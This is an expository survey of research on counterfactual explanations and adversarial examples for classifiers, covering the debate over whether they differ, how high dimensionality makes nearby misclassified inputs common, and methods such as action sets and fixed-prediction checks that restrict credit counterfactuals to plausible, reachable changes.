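Writing about DeepFool, Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name" and added that the two searches are the same "under the right choice of distance function". They thought attackers had not chosen the right function, because attacks tend to make small changes to many variables instead of changing only a few. Their second distinction was that adversarial images don't come from a possible world.

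Browne and Swift reject both distinctions. They answer the argument from distance with an attack by Su and colleagues that changes a single pixel, which in most cases is enough to make a network misclassify the image as at least one other class. This change is as sparse as possible, but it explains nothing. They answer the argument from possible worlds by pointing out that an adversarial image, however contrived, can exist as a physical print and still fool a classifier when photographed with a cheap camera.

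Browne and Swift argue that searching for a counterfactual explanation and searching for an adversarial input are formally equivalent, and that the difference is whether the features mean anything to the person who receives the explanation. Income and body-mass index do, unlike the redness of one pixel. They imagine explaining an image's classification in terms of a network's internal units. The network classified the image as a building because a unit that usually responds to hubcaps had an activation of 0.32, and it would have classified the image as a car if the activation had been 0.87. Such an explanation would require researchers to know what the units respond to, and many units respond to unrelated things or to nothing recognisable.

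The one-pixel attack shows that sparsity is not enough for an explanation. Meaningful features are not enough for a good one either, since everyone understands what a late payment is and the search still returned minus 1.4 of them. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) adds evidence that meaningful features do not separate counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Researchers have designed attacks on tabular data such as credit files, where every column has a clear meaning. Ballet and colleagues used experts' judgements to find features that seem irrelevant to a decision, and concentrated the changes there so that nobody would notice. Other researchers, working with pixels, have produced apparently meaningful counterfactuals for images.

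### Different aims

Verma and colleagues accept that the optimisation problems are similar but say that the "desiderata are different". An attacker wants changes that people will not notice, while someone explaining a decision wants them to be few, realistic and actionable.

This describes most published work well, but users' aims vary. Freiesleben observes that an applicant may want a counterfactual in order to deceive the lender, and that an attacker may want a realistic file because it attracts less suspicion. Under a definition based on aims, the same altered file would be an explanation or an attack depending on who used it. Freiesleben wants a definition that does not depend on intentions.

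Developers have also deliberately used adversarial search to generate explanations. Moore, Hammerla and Watkins (2019), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples*, trained a small neural network on the German loan data. For each applicant, their method follows the gradient from the original file towards approval and stops when the network approves. It has no distance term and relies on starting from the applicant's own file to keep the result close. Without constraints, this search typically changes every feature, so the method permits changes to only a few, and a developer can forbid changes in the wrong direction, such as a lower age. These constraints, which make the result usable as advice, are additions to the attack. Freiesleben objects that following the gradient in this way does not guarantee the nearest counterfactual, and that a more distant one has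 less explanatory power.

### Misclassification and the two extra pets

Freiesleben defines a counterfactual as the nearest input to which the model gives a different output, whether that output is right or wrong. An adversarial example must lie within some chosen distance of the original input and receive a different output that is wrong. An output is wrong if it differs from the true label, which for images usually comes from a human judge.

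The supporting argument uses the example of a perfect classifier, which correctly labels every input that has a correct label. A counterfactual search starting from a handwritten 3 could find a similar-looking 9, which the classifier would correctly label as a 9. No altered image can fool this classifier, so it has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. The two terms therefore cannot mean the same thing.

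The argument establishes that much, but it is less reassuring about the search, because even a perfect classifier must give outputs for inputs that have no correct label. For example, there is no fact about whether an applicant with minus 1.4 late payments would repay. A lender's model could approve that input without contradicting any true label, so the input would not be adversarial under Freiesleben's definition. The plain search could still return it, and it would be just as useless to a real applicant as an adversarial input.

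Freiesleben also gives an example from lending. An applicant enters her age, salary, capital, number of open loans and number of pets in an online form, and the bank refuses her a loan. A counterfactual explanation might be that she would have got the loan with €5,000 more in annual salary and one fewer open loan. She could instead trick the bank into granting the loan by declaring two more pets than she has, which she probably won't have to prove.

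The example combines a false statement with a feature that presumably has no bearing on repayment, but either can occur without the other. Suppose the applicant earns £30,000 but declares £45,000. If people who really earn £45,000 repay, the model has classified the declared file correctly. By the formal definition this file is not adversarial, even though she has deceived the bank. Now suppose she truthfully declares two pets she has just adopted, and the bank approves her because of them. The reason for the approval is unrelated to repayment. If she would not have repaid before adopting them, she still won't, so the approval is a mistake.

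The pets are therefore a good example of an attack because they are irrelevant to repayment. Freiesleben suggests a definition along these lines, in which an input is adversarial if a small change to a causally irrelevant feature changes the prediction without justification. Using this definition requires at least some knowledge of what causes repayment. Freiesleben acknowledges that such knowledge is hard to obtain and that causal models may not suit pixels at all.

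An attack in this sense can also be an excellent explanation. If two extra pets are the smallest change that wins approval, the altered file is also a counterfactual, and it shows that the bank's model uses the number of pets. The applicant could use that to contest the refusal, which may itself be wrong. In the experiments of Pawelczyk and colleagues, the German Credit models were right only 71% to 72% of the time. If she would have repaid the loan, the original file was misclassified, and adding the pets corrects the prediction.

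Freiesleben sees closeness as a second, less important difference. An attacker can use any input that is close enough to the original, and may prefer one well past the decision boundary because it is more likely to fool other models too. Carlini and Wagner used such high-confidence examples to transfer attacks from an undefended network to a defended one. Unnecessary changes do more harm in an explanation. If the altered file also lists a female applicant as male when the other changes would have been enough, she will wrongly conclude that her gender affected the decision.

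### What the objectives leave out

None of the three objectives contains the true label. Suppose two lenders use models with identical weights, and both models favour applicants who have lived at the same address for longer. At one lender, such applicants do repay more often, but at the other the pattern is an accident of a small set of past loans. An applicant refused by both gets the same counterfactual from each, with the same distance and score. At the second lender, unlike the first, the extra time at her address is unrelated to repayment, so it might lead that lender to approve someone who will not repay.

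The shared mathematics therefore cannot show whether a particular counterfactual is adversarial. Being valid and close to the original is no evidence either way, because a successful attack has both properties. To tell whether a counterfactual is adversarial, a lender needs information that the plain search does not use.

Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether decision makers who issue counterfactual explanations are tricking their own models. Under Freiesleben's definition, a lender tricks its model only when the counterfactual it issues describes someone who would not repay.

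## How high-dimensional inputs lead the search away from real data

The loan model above has four features. A small greyscale image of a handwritten digit has 784, one per pixel, and a photograph can have more than 150,000. As the number of features grows, the search can reach the decision boundary by making many changes that are each too small to matter. It also has more ways to combine values that never occur together. Both effects appear even in a linear model.

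### Small changes that add up

Suppose a lender standardises *d* features and gives each a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and an applicant's score is 1 too low. The formula for a linear score gives a nearest counterfactual that changes every feature by 10/*d* standard deviations and lies at a Euclidean distance of 10/√*d* from the applicant. The last two columns of the table describe a different applicant, discussed below.

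| Features | Change per feature, score 1 too low | Total distance | Change per feature, score one standard deviation too low | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |

If one standard deviation of income is £20,000, the applicant needs an extra £2,000 of income and 99 other small changes in the model with 100 features. With 10,000 features, she needs an extra £20. The altered file would still seem to describe the same kind of borrower, but the model's decision changes.

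Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave this as the main reason attacks on neural networks succeed. They limited the change to each pixel instead of the total distance. If an attacker moves each of *n* pixels by ε in the direction that helps the attack, and the average size of a weight is *a*, the score moves by ε*an*. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the change to each pixel stays the same.

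They demonstrated this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A logistic regression that distinguished 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%. They then made every pixel lighter or darker by a quarter of the full range, whichever moved the score toward the wrong digit. The error rate rose to 99%, although people can still read the digits.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) needed much smaller changes because they searched for the nearest image that a network would put in another class. Two small networks misclassified every digit after a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise with a typical size of 0.1 caused no errors in the same networks. When much heavier noise made the digits hardly readable, 51% of the classifications were still correct.

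Random noise barely changes the score because its effects mostly cancel out. In the loan model with 10,000 features, the nearest counterfactual raises the score by 1, whereas a random change of the same length typically moves it by about 0.01. A model can therefore tolerate large random errors in its inputs and still have a counterfactual very close to each input.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score itself also grows with the number of features. They enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, giving 51 times as many features, and trained a linear classifier at each size. Making the classifiers misclassify 99% of the test digits took a total change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. That is about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes, so the extra pixels did not make the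 images easier to attack.

The objection applies to the loan example too. If the features are independent, applicants' scores have a standard deviation of 0.1√*d*. A score that is 1 too low is therefore five standard deviations short with four features, but only a tenth of a standard deviation short with 10,000. If the shortfall is instead held at one standard deviation, the applicant has a counterfactual at a distance of 1, however many features there are. The change per feature still shrinks as features are added, but more slowly than with a fixed shortfall of 1. If the features all repeat the same information, as neighbouring pixels in an enlarged image nearly do, the change per feature does not shrink.

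For a linear classifier with its boundary at a score of zero, the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that a small change to the input can flip the decision if the score's magnitude is much smaller than the length of the weight vector, ‖*w*‖. Adding features makes this more likely only if they increase ‖*w*‖ faster than they move typical scores away from zero.

### Features that move together

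Euclidean distance also does not account for how features depend on one another. Suppose an applicant's income and the amount paid into her bank account each month have a correlation of 0.95. Raising both by one standard deviation gives a distance of 1.41, and so does raising one and lowering the other by the same amount. But people with high incomes almost always have large amounts paid in, so the gap between the two standardised features has a standard deviation of only 0.32. Moving the features in opposite directions changes that gap by 2, or 6.3 standard deviations.

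Because the Mahalanobis distance takes correlation into account, it is 6.3 for moving the features in opposite directions but 1.01 for raising both. Freiesleben suggests that distances that favour changing few features often preserve such dependencies in tabular data. Changing a single feature can still break them, since raising income alone by one standard deviation gives a Mahalanobis distance of 3.2.

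The model's weights determine the direction of the search. Suppose lender A gives both features a weight of 0.5, while lender B gives income a weight of 1.5 and payments into the account a weight of −0.5. Both approve anyone who scores 0 or more. If the features are normally distributed, the two lenders make the same decision for about 90% of applicants, because their models differ only in the weight they put on the gap between the features. An applicant who is one standard deviation below average on both features scores −1 with each lender.

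| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Change to income, in standard deviations | +1 | +0.6 |
| Change to payments into the account | +1 | −0.2 |
| Euclidean distance | 1.41 | 0.63 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.01 | 2.54 |
| Other lender's score for this counterfactual | 0 (approved) | −0.8 (refused) |

Lender B's counterfactual is less than half as far away in Euclidean distance, but it describes a less likely person, who earns more yet has less paid into her account. This kind of mismatch can occur between any two features. Four features form 6 pairs, and the 784 pixels of a digit image form 306,936.

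Freiesleben adds a more general reason why the search leaves the data in image classification. Images from different classes usually lie far apart on the thin data manifold, but the model must also assign every input off the manifold to one of a few classes. So an input that is close to a real image but is assigned to a different class is probably unlike anything in the training data.

### Competing explanations

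Researchers disagree about why classifiers have adversarial examples so close to real inputs, and each explanation has different consequences for counterfactuals. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets, which random sampling almost never finds even though there is one near every real case. If so, an applicant who followed a counterfactual's advice only approximately could miss the pocket and be refused.

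Goodfellow and colleagues found that when they moved a digit steadily in the direction of an attack, the network kept misclassifying it over a wide range, which is evidence that adversarial inputs are not confined to small pockets. They argue that networks behave almost linearly, so the same direction works across broad regions and for many inputs. An applicant could then go further than the advice requires and still be approved, but the model's confidence would be poor evidence that her new file was plausible, because a nearly linear score can keep rising far from any real data. When the researchers gave a digit classifier 10,000 images of random noise, it assigned 98% of them to a digit with a probability above 0.5, and its average confidence in these mistakes was 93%.

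Tanay and Griffin reply that linearity and a large number of features are not enough to produce adversarial inputs. They created images of 10,000 pixels in which the left half was random noise and the right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half. Moving an image from the black class to the decision boundary turned its right half grey, which people would also place between the two classes. The search therefore gave a sensible result with as many features as the largest loan model above.

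They attribute adversarial examples to the angle of the model's boundary. The boundary can tilt along a direction in which real cases barely vary, with almost no loss of accuracy. It then passes close to the data, as lender B's does. In their experiments, the strongest adversarial examples came from overfitted classifiers, and a suitable penalty on large weights during training prevented them. Such a penalty would favour lender A's weights over lender B's. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) makes the same argument with images defined by only two numbers, so a lender that uses a few highly correlated features can have this problem too.

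In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) connect the problem to ordinary model errors. For a simple synthetic dataset with many dimensions, they prove a bound that links any model's error rate to the average distance from an input to the nearest error. Even a model with a very low error rate can therefore have an error close to a typical input, and a search for the nearest change of class may find it.

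Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that attacks exploit patterns that predict the correct label but are fragile and incomprehensible to people. To test this, they trained models on data in which only the fragile patterns matched the labels, and the models still worked on ordinary images. If they are right, a counterfactual can be faithful to the model, and even reflect a real pattern in the data, without meaning anything to the person who receives it.

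*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that only some attacks exploit fragile predictive patterns in the data. Others do not use predictive patterns and seem to exploit blind spots of one particular set of weights. The paper calls these "adversarial bugs". Retraining a model should remove many of them, but not the fragile patterns in the data.

### Recent work on images

Two papers from 2025 trace adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their representations overlap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* argues that an attack can change many unrelated features slightly and affect the target through the overlaps. A counterfactual found this way would list unrelated changes. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* finds that superposition is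 sufficient for such attacks but not necessary. It also finds that correlations in the input data influence which features overlap, which could explain why separately trained models share weaknesses.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated in how many directions the images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence vary. They generated these images by repeatedly starting from random noise and changing it until the network reached that confidence. For small colour images with 3,072 values, they found about 3,060 directions, compared with about 10 for real images of a class. A second measure gave at least 500 for the generated images and about 20 for real ones.

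If the region for "cat" extends in almost every direction, an image of a dog or an aeroplane is likely to be close to it. In a simplified geometric model of such regions, the average squared distance from a random image fell from about 500 to about 50 as the number of dimensions rose to the maximum. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were harder to attack, but even the most robust networks had regions with far more dimensions than the real classes. The figure of 3,060 may be partly due to the random starting images, which already vary in every direction. The experiments used only images, so they don't show how large the approval region of a credit model is.

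*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) reports that methods designed to follow the data manifold, and so stay among realistic images, can still end at adversarial examples, some of them on the manifold. The paper's own method also uses a distance that reflects which changes matter to human perception.

### Is the counterfactual connected to a real case?

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, proposed a test for whether a counterfactual is an artefact of the fitted model. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it, without crossing the decision boundary, to a training case that the model correctly places in the same class. A counterfactual approval, for example, is unjustified if it lies in an isolated region that contains no correctly approved training case.

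Nobody can check every point on every path, so for a refused applicant the test uses a chain of points instead.

1. Find the nearest training case that the model correctly approved, and draw a ball around the applicant that just reaches it.
2. Generate many random points inside the ball and keep those that the model approves.
3. Group the kept points and the real case with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm. It puts two points in the same group if a chain of short steps connects them. The longest step allowed is the largest distance between any generated point and its nearest neighbour.
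4. Count the points in the real case's group as justified.
5. For every other group, extend the search outwards to the next nearest approved case, and the next. If the group never connects to one, count its points as unjustified.

The table shows the results for held-out cases. All but one of the classifiers were random forests, which here combined the votes of 200 decision trees. The other was a support vector machine with a smooth, curved boundary.

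| Dataset | Classifier | Cases with unjustified counterfactuals nearby | Average share of nearby counterfactuals that were unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | Random forest | 41% | 0.05% |
| Half-moons (synthetic) | Random forest | 37% | 7.0% |
| Boston house prices | Random forest | 63% | 16.0% |
| Boston house prices | Support vector machine | 29% | 6.1% |
| Criminal reoffending | Random forest | 81% | 26.6% |

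In a second experiment, Laugel and colleagues ran three published counterfactual methods only on cases where the share was above 25%. Some Iris cases met this threshold, which is hard to reconcile with the average for Iris. On the reoffending data, 94% to 98% of the counterfactuals were justified, compared with only 63% to 70% on Iris. An unjustified region near an applicant is therefore a risk, but a method will not necessarily return a point from it.

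The risk also depends on the model. For the Boston data, switching from the random forest to the support vector machine more than halved the share of cases at risk. *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanations In Machine Learning* likewise finds that the learning algorithm has a large effect, and that methods can reduce the risk by returning counterfactuals further from the original case.

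Laugel and colleagues designed the test for data with few features, and it is hard to extend to many features because it relies on random sampling. In a 100-dimensional ball, only 0.003% of the volume lies within 90% of the radius, so almost every random point falls near the surface. A search for the nearest counterfactual looks for points near the centre, where the test would take very few samples.

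Files that no applicant could have can also pass the test. A logistic regression never has an unjustified counterfactual, because all the inputs it approves form one unbroken region. The earlier applicant's file with minus 1.4 late payments therefore counts as justified. Laugel and colleagues report that, in early experiments, adversarial examples seemed to meet their definition.

*Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) pairs the connection test with a measure of proximity. The measure takes the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest correctly classified case of its class and divides it by the distance from that case to its own nearest neighbour in the class. For one flower, two methods returned counterfactuals with ratios of 0.82 and 12.98, and the second lay far from any real flower of its class. The measure could flag a distant counterfactual that the connection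 test accepts.

### Does a second model agree?

Another way to look for artefacts is to retrain the model and check whether the new version also gives the counterfactual the desired output. Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) did this with neural networks in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*. They found counterfactuals for one network, then trained 100 more with the same settings after removing a single training case, and another 100 after changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. The invalidation rate is the average share of new networks that do not give a counterfactual the desired output.

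The table shows the rates for three credit datasets. The first two methods minimise the L1 or Euclidean distance. The third is an attack that searches within a small radius and increases the radius until the output changes.

| Dataset | Change in training | L1 | Euclidean | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | One case removed | 41% | 36% | 28% |
| German Credit | New seed | 56% | 56% | 61% |
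| US home-equity credit | One case removed | 30% | 55% | 4% |
| US home-equity credit | New seed | 43% | 61% | 11% |
| Taiwanese credit | One case removed | 30% | 27% | 4% |
| Taiwanese credit | New seed | 78% | 72% | 24% |

A counterfactual can fail this test without being an artefact. The nearest counterfactual lies on or just past the boundary, so if retraining moves the boundary slightly in a random direction, about half of such counterfactuals will end up on the wrong side. This alone may explain an invalidation rate near 50%. The rates of 72% and 78% for Taiwanese credit are harder to explain this way, and suggest that the first network often approved files that most similar networks would refuse.

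Moving a counterfactual further from the applicant does not reliably make new networks less likely to reject it. Across the six datasets in the study, distance explained between 1% and 17% of the variation in rejection rates. Moving further past a linear model's single boundary makes approval safer, but a neural network's boundary can bend, so a file that moves away from one part of it may approach another.

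Black and colleagues therefore looked for nearby points where the network was confident and its output changed slowly. On the three credit datasets, this reduced the invalidation rate to zero when they retrained the network without one training case and to at most 12% when they retrained it with a different seed. However, the counterfactuals required larger changes to the input. For home-equity credit, the average Euclidean distance rose from 0.11 to 1.71 when the search started from the nearest counterfactual. Searching through a generative model without this extra step gave invalidation rates of 15% to 35% on these datasets after a change of seed.

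A lender may also have several models that are about equally accurate. Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, studied 24 linear models of the German Credit dataset and allowed each applicant a total change of up to two standard deviations. On average, 92.5% of applicants could satisfy a given model, but only 57.2% could satisfy all 24 with a single set of changes. If applicants could make different changes for each model, 64.4% could satisfy all 24. Most of the drop therefore came from applicants whom at least one model would refuse whatever they changed within the limit.

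Jabbari also searched for the nearest counterfactual that 12 neural networks would all classify as the desired outcome, then tested it on 50 new networks. On most datasets, none of these counterfactuals worked on all 50, and on the best dataset only 2% did. This is a strict test, because even if a counterfactual had an independent 98% chance of working on each new network, it would work on all 50 only 36% of the time. Still, the result shows that a counterfactual that works on 12 networks won't necessarily work on 50 others.

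Agreement between models also does not show that a counterfactual makes sense. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, images designed to fool one network also fooled a smaller one 20.3% of the time, although random noise with a larger typical size caused no errors. Goodfellow and colleagues trained 12 networks from different random seeds and combined their predictions. Attacks designed for one of the networks still made the combined prediction wrong 87.9% of the time. These attacks changed every pixel by a quarter of its range, which took them well past the decision boundary, unlike the nearest counterfactuals that often failed after retraining.

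The same can happen with the refused loan applicant. Her counterfactual, with minus 1.4 late payments, scores exactly 0, so a slightly different model might refuse it. If the lender makes every change 10% larger, the file has minus 1.54 late payments and scores 0.1. Linear models with nearly the same weights will all approve it. The altered file then passes both tests, even though nobody can have a negative number of late payments.

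## Restricting which values and features may change

A developer can rule out minus 1.4 late payments by setting that feature's lower limit to zero. But limits on single features don't rule out every impossible file, because some combine values that are each allowed but cannot occur together. The simplest cases come from the way lenders store categories.

### Categories and special codes

Most models store a category as a row of zeros with a single 1, a format called one-hot coding. Suppose a lender records housing as "owns", "rents" or "lives rent-free", and its model gives these options weights of 0.4, 0 and 0.2. An applicant who rents would raise their score by 0.4 by becoming an owner. A search that treats the three numbers as unrelated features can set both "owns" and "lives rent-free" to 1 and raise the score by 0.6, even if it uses only the values 0 and 1.

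The FICO credit data, which describe homeowners with a line of credit, have a further complication. One column holds the number of months since the homeowner's last delinquency, meaning an overdue payment. Russell lists three codes that can appear there instead of a number:

- −7 means that the condition was not met, for example because there has been no delinquency.
- −8 means that there are no usable accounts or inquiries.
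- −9 means that there is no credit-bureau record or no investigation.

A search that treats the codes as numbers would place someone who has never missed a payment (−7) closer to someone who missed one this month (0) than to someone who missed one two years ago (24).

Statisticians therefore often split such a column into four features, one for the number of months and three that show whether each code applies (1) or not (0). When a code applies, the number of months is set to a fixed filler value, usually 0. This turns the 23 columns of the FICO data into 56 features. Russell reports that linear models perform substantially better with this encoding, but it also allows a search to produce impossible results, such as a homeowner who has never missed a payment, has no bureau record and missed a payment 15 months ago.

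### Russell's mixed polytope

Russell excludes these files with a set of linear constraints. They enclose a flat-sided region that he calls the "mixed polytope". For the column above, let *d*₇, *d*₈ and *d*₉ be the features for the three codes, and let *d*ₙ be an extra variable that equals 1 when an ordinary number applies. The number of months is *c*, its lowest and highest permitted values are *L* and *U*, and the filler value is *F*. The constraints are

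- *d*₇ + *d*₈ + *d*₉ + *d*ₙ = 1
- *c* = *F* − *l* + *u*
- 0 ≤ *l* ≤ (*F* − *L*)*d*ₙ
- 0 ≤ *u* ≤ (*U* − *F*)*d*ₙ

Here *l* and *u* are the amounts by which *c* lies below or above the filler value *F*. (Russell's paper prints the limit on *l* with the opposite sign, which would stop *c* from falling below *F*.) If code −7 applies, *d*₇ is 1, so *d*ₙ must be 0. Both limits are then zero, and *c* stays at *F*. If an ordinary number applies, *d*ₙ is 1 and *c* can lie anywhere between *L* and *U*.

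These constraints still permit half of one code and half of another, since the halves add up to 1. Russell therefore requires each *d* to be exactly 0 or 1. This makes the search an integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard software can find its best solution. Another constraint requires the model's output to be an approval, so nobody has to raise λ until the output is close enough. The method works only for linear models.

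Every credit file that the method returns has possible values, but the homeowner may be unable to reach it. In one of Russell's examples, a refused homeowner had missed a payment three months earlier. The nearest counterfactual assigns her the code −7, as if she had never missed a payment, and makes her last credit inquiry 14 months old. Later suggestions assign her the code −9 in several columns, as if the bureau had no record of her. Another refused homeowner received a more useful explanation, that he would have been approved if his external risk estimate had been 72 instead of −9, so his only problem was a missing score.

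### Action sets

Ustun and colleagues restrict the changes as well as the values. For an applicant with features *x*, the action set *A*(*x*) contains every change she may make. Their method searches this set for the least costly change *a* for which the model approves *x* + *a*. Because the set depends on *x*, the rules for a feature can differ between applicants.

The method cannot change immutable features. Some features are conditionally immutable, meaning that whether a person can change them depends on the feature's current value. For example, the method may suggest gaining a doctorate but not undoing one. Counts must stay whole and non-negative, so the method never suggests the half credit card mentioned earlier or minus one card, an example from an earlier workshop paper by Spangher and Ustun.

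The integer programme uses a list of options for each feature, including no change, and assigns each option a cost. The solver picks one option per feature to make up the shortfall in the applicant's score at the lowest total cost. Developers can choose almost any cost formula because the software calculates the costs in advance. They can also add rules such as "change at most one of these two features". A continuous feature such as income can take only the listed values. Ustun and colleagues prove that this restriction never makes approval look impossible when it isn't, as long as the list includes both ends of the permitted range. In their experiments, the solver took less than a tenth of a second per person.

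They measure cost in percentiles of the population. In one version, the cost is the largest shift in any feature, so a lowest cost of 0.25 means every route to approval moves some feature by at least 25 percentiles. Another version assigns higher costs to changes near the top of the range, so raising income from the 90th to the 95th percentile has over six times the cost of raising it from the 50th to the 55th.

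### The loan example with permitted changes only

The refused applicant from the earlier example is 40 years old and has an income of £30,000, two open loans and no late payments. The table adds restrictions one at a time and gives the nearest counterfactual at each step, measured by standardised Euclidean distance.

| Restrictions | Income | Open loans | Age | Late payments | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
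| None | £40,000 | 1.4 | 41.2 | −1.4 | 1.00 |
| Late payments at least zero | £49,600 | 0.82 | 42.4 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Age also fixed | £50,000 | 0.8 | 40 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Loans also whole | £53,333 | 1 | 40 | 0 | 1.43 |

With all three restrictions, she has to close one loan and earn £23,333 more. Nearly all the extra distance comes from ruling out a negative number of late payments.

A solver can find the answer in the last row by splitting the problem. It first allows fractional loans and gets 0.8 loans. Since the number must be whole, it solves the problem twice more, once with at least one loan and once with none. With no loans, she needs only £6,667 more income, but the distance is larger, at 1.70, so the solver returns the answer with one loan.

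The best answer depends on the distance measure. With the L1 distance, she could earn an extra £40,000 and close no loans, earn an extra £23,333 and close one loan, or earn an extra £6,667 and close both, and each option would have the same distance of 2.

Ustun and colleagues suggest giving applicants a "flipset", a list of alternative changes that would each win approval. Spangher and Ustun explain that one suggestion is not enough because an applicant may face an obstacle that nobody else knows about. The algorithm finds the change it scores as easiest for each combination of features. This applicant's list would have two entries, one that changes both income and loans and one that changes income alone. Closing both loans and earning £6,667 more might be the only change she could manage, but the list would leave it out because it changes the same two features as the first entry.

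### When no permitted change works

Suppose she can raise her income by at most £5,000. Closing both loans adds 0.83 to her score and the extra income adds 0.125, which leaves her 0.04 short. No permitted change would get her the loan. An integer-programme solver can prove this, whereas a gradient search that finds nothing may have missed a solution.

Ustun and colleagues used this to audit models trained on the records of 30,000 credit-card customers. They assumed that customers could change their spending and payments and gain education, but could change nothing else. They trained nine logistic regressions with increasingly strong penalties on the weights, which had little effect on accuracy. With a weak penalty, every refused customer had a permitted route to approval. Stronger penalties removed features that customers could change, which left some customers with no route and raised the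 median difficulty of the changes the others needed from 0.20 to 0.39. They traced the refusals with no route to a feature that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted, and suggest recording only whether someone has defaulted recently.

The training data also affect the cost. In another experiment, with data on 150,000 people, Ustun and colleagues trained one model on a representative sample and another on the same sample without anyone under 35. They set both models to approve 10% of people and permitted the same changes, but the median cost for young adults was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second.

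### Checking every file within reach

The integer programme of Ustun and colleagues works only for linear models. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) presents a check that works for any model. It looks for fixed predictions, which are refusals that no permitted change can reverse. The check uses the reachable set, which contains every combination of feature values that a person could reach through permitted changes.

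1. Write the rules for the features as constraints.
2. Ask a solver for the smallest permitted change and record the resulting file.
3. Forbid that change and ask again. Repeat until the solver proves that no changes are left.
4. Run the model on every recorded file. If it approves at least one, the person has recourse. If it refuses them all, the prediction is fixed.

If the list is incomplete and contains no approved file, the check is inconclusive. The number of files grows exponentially with the number of features, so the researchers divide the features into groups that no rule connects, list the possibilities for each group and combine them. They can reuse the same list for any number of models. The method needs features with a limited number of values, so they group quantities such as income into bands.

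They illustrate the problem with two yes-or-no features, whether someone has applied before and whether they are at least 60. Both can change only from no to yes, so the reachable set of a person with two yeses contains only their current file. In their invented data, the most accurate model refuses exactly this group, which contains 42 of the 150 people.

A lender can sometimes show that an applicant has recourse without running the model on the files that applicant could reach. Suppose 1,000 past borrowers repaid, and 50 of them had files that the applicant could reach. If the model wrongly refuses fewer than 50 of the 1,000, it must approve at least one of those 50 files.

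Kothari and colleagues applied the full check to three credit datasets. They used only rules that hold for everyone, such as physical limits, correct encodings and a ban on changing protected attributes. They then ran Ustun and colleagues' method, which works for the logistic regressions, and the DiCE software. All figures are percentages of the people each model refused.

| Data | Model | Fixed predictions | Ustun and colleagues: change breaks a rule | DiCE: change breaks a rule | DiCE: misses a permitted change |
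|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | Logistic regression | 22.2% | 41.1% | 34.4% | 21.0% |
| FICO | XGBoost | 22.3% | – | 42.1% | 21.1% |
| FICO | Random forest | 31.3% | – | 29.5% | 19.8% |
| German Credit | Logistic regression | 7.4% | 2.2% | 16.6% | 0.9% |
| German Credit | XGBoost | 7.1% | – | 23.1% | 0.0% |
| German Credit | Random forest | 28.6% | – | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Logistic regression | 15.6% | 40.7% | 34.6% | 4.7% |
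| Give Me Some Credit | XGBoost | 16.5% | – | 34.7% | 5.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Random forest | 0.2% | – | 57.7% | 2.3% |

In these tests, both methods enforced only rules about single features, but the rules they broke connected several. The Give Me Some Credit data record monthly income as three yes-or-no features: at least $3,000, at least $5,000 and at least $10,000. A method that ignores the connection between them can suggest an income that is at least $10,000 but not at least $5,000. Such errors can be hard to spot when a suggestion changes many features. On the FICO data, about 27% of people received one that changed five or more.

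Rule-breaking suggestions can also hide that a person has no recourse. For the logistic regression on the FICO data, the method of Ustun and colleagues returned a change for 85.9% of refused people, but only 77.8% had any permitted route, so at least 8.1% received impossible advice when they had no recourse. Given only the simplest rules, such as fixed features and whole numbers, the method returned a change for 99.9%. DiCE often missed permitted routes that did exist. For the XGBoost model, which combines many small decision trees, it found nothing for 42.7% of refused people, about half of whom had a permitted route.

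The choice of model also affects how many people receive fixed predictions. On the FICO data, the random forest and XGBoost were almost equally accurate, but the share of refused applicants with fixed predictions was nine percentage points higher for the forest. On Give Me Some Credit, the forest gave almost no fixed predictions. That low rate doesn't necessarily make it the better model for borrowers, because a single approved file is enough to pass the check, even if it lies in an isolated region of approval like those that Laugel and colleagues found in random forests.

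### Whole groups and continuous features

A lender that checks only its existing data can miss future applicants who would have no recourse. Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, check all possible applicants in a group at once, provided that the model is linear. On the FICO data they examined 155 groups, each defined by a combination of immutable features. In 37.4% of the groups, everyone in the training data had recourse but some other possible applicant did not. However, they count any applicant who satisfies the rules and stays within the range of each feature in the data as possible, so some of the missed applicants may be people who would never exist.

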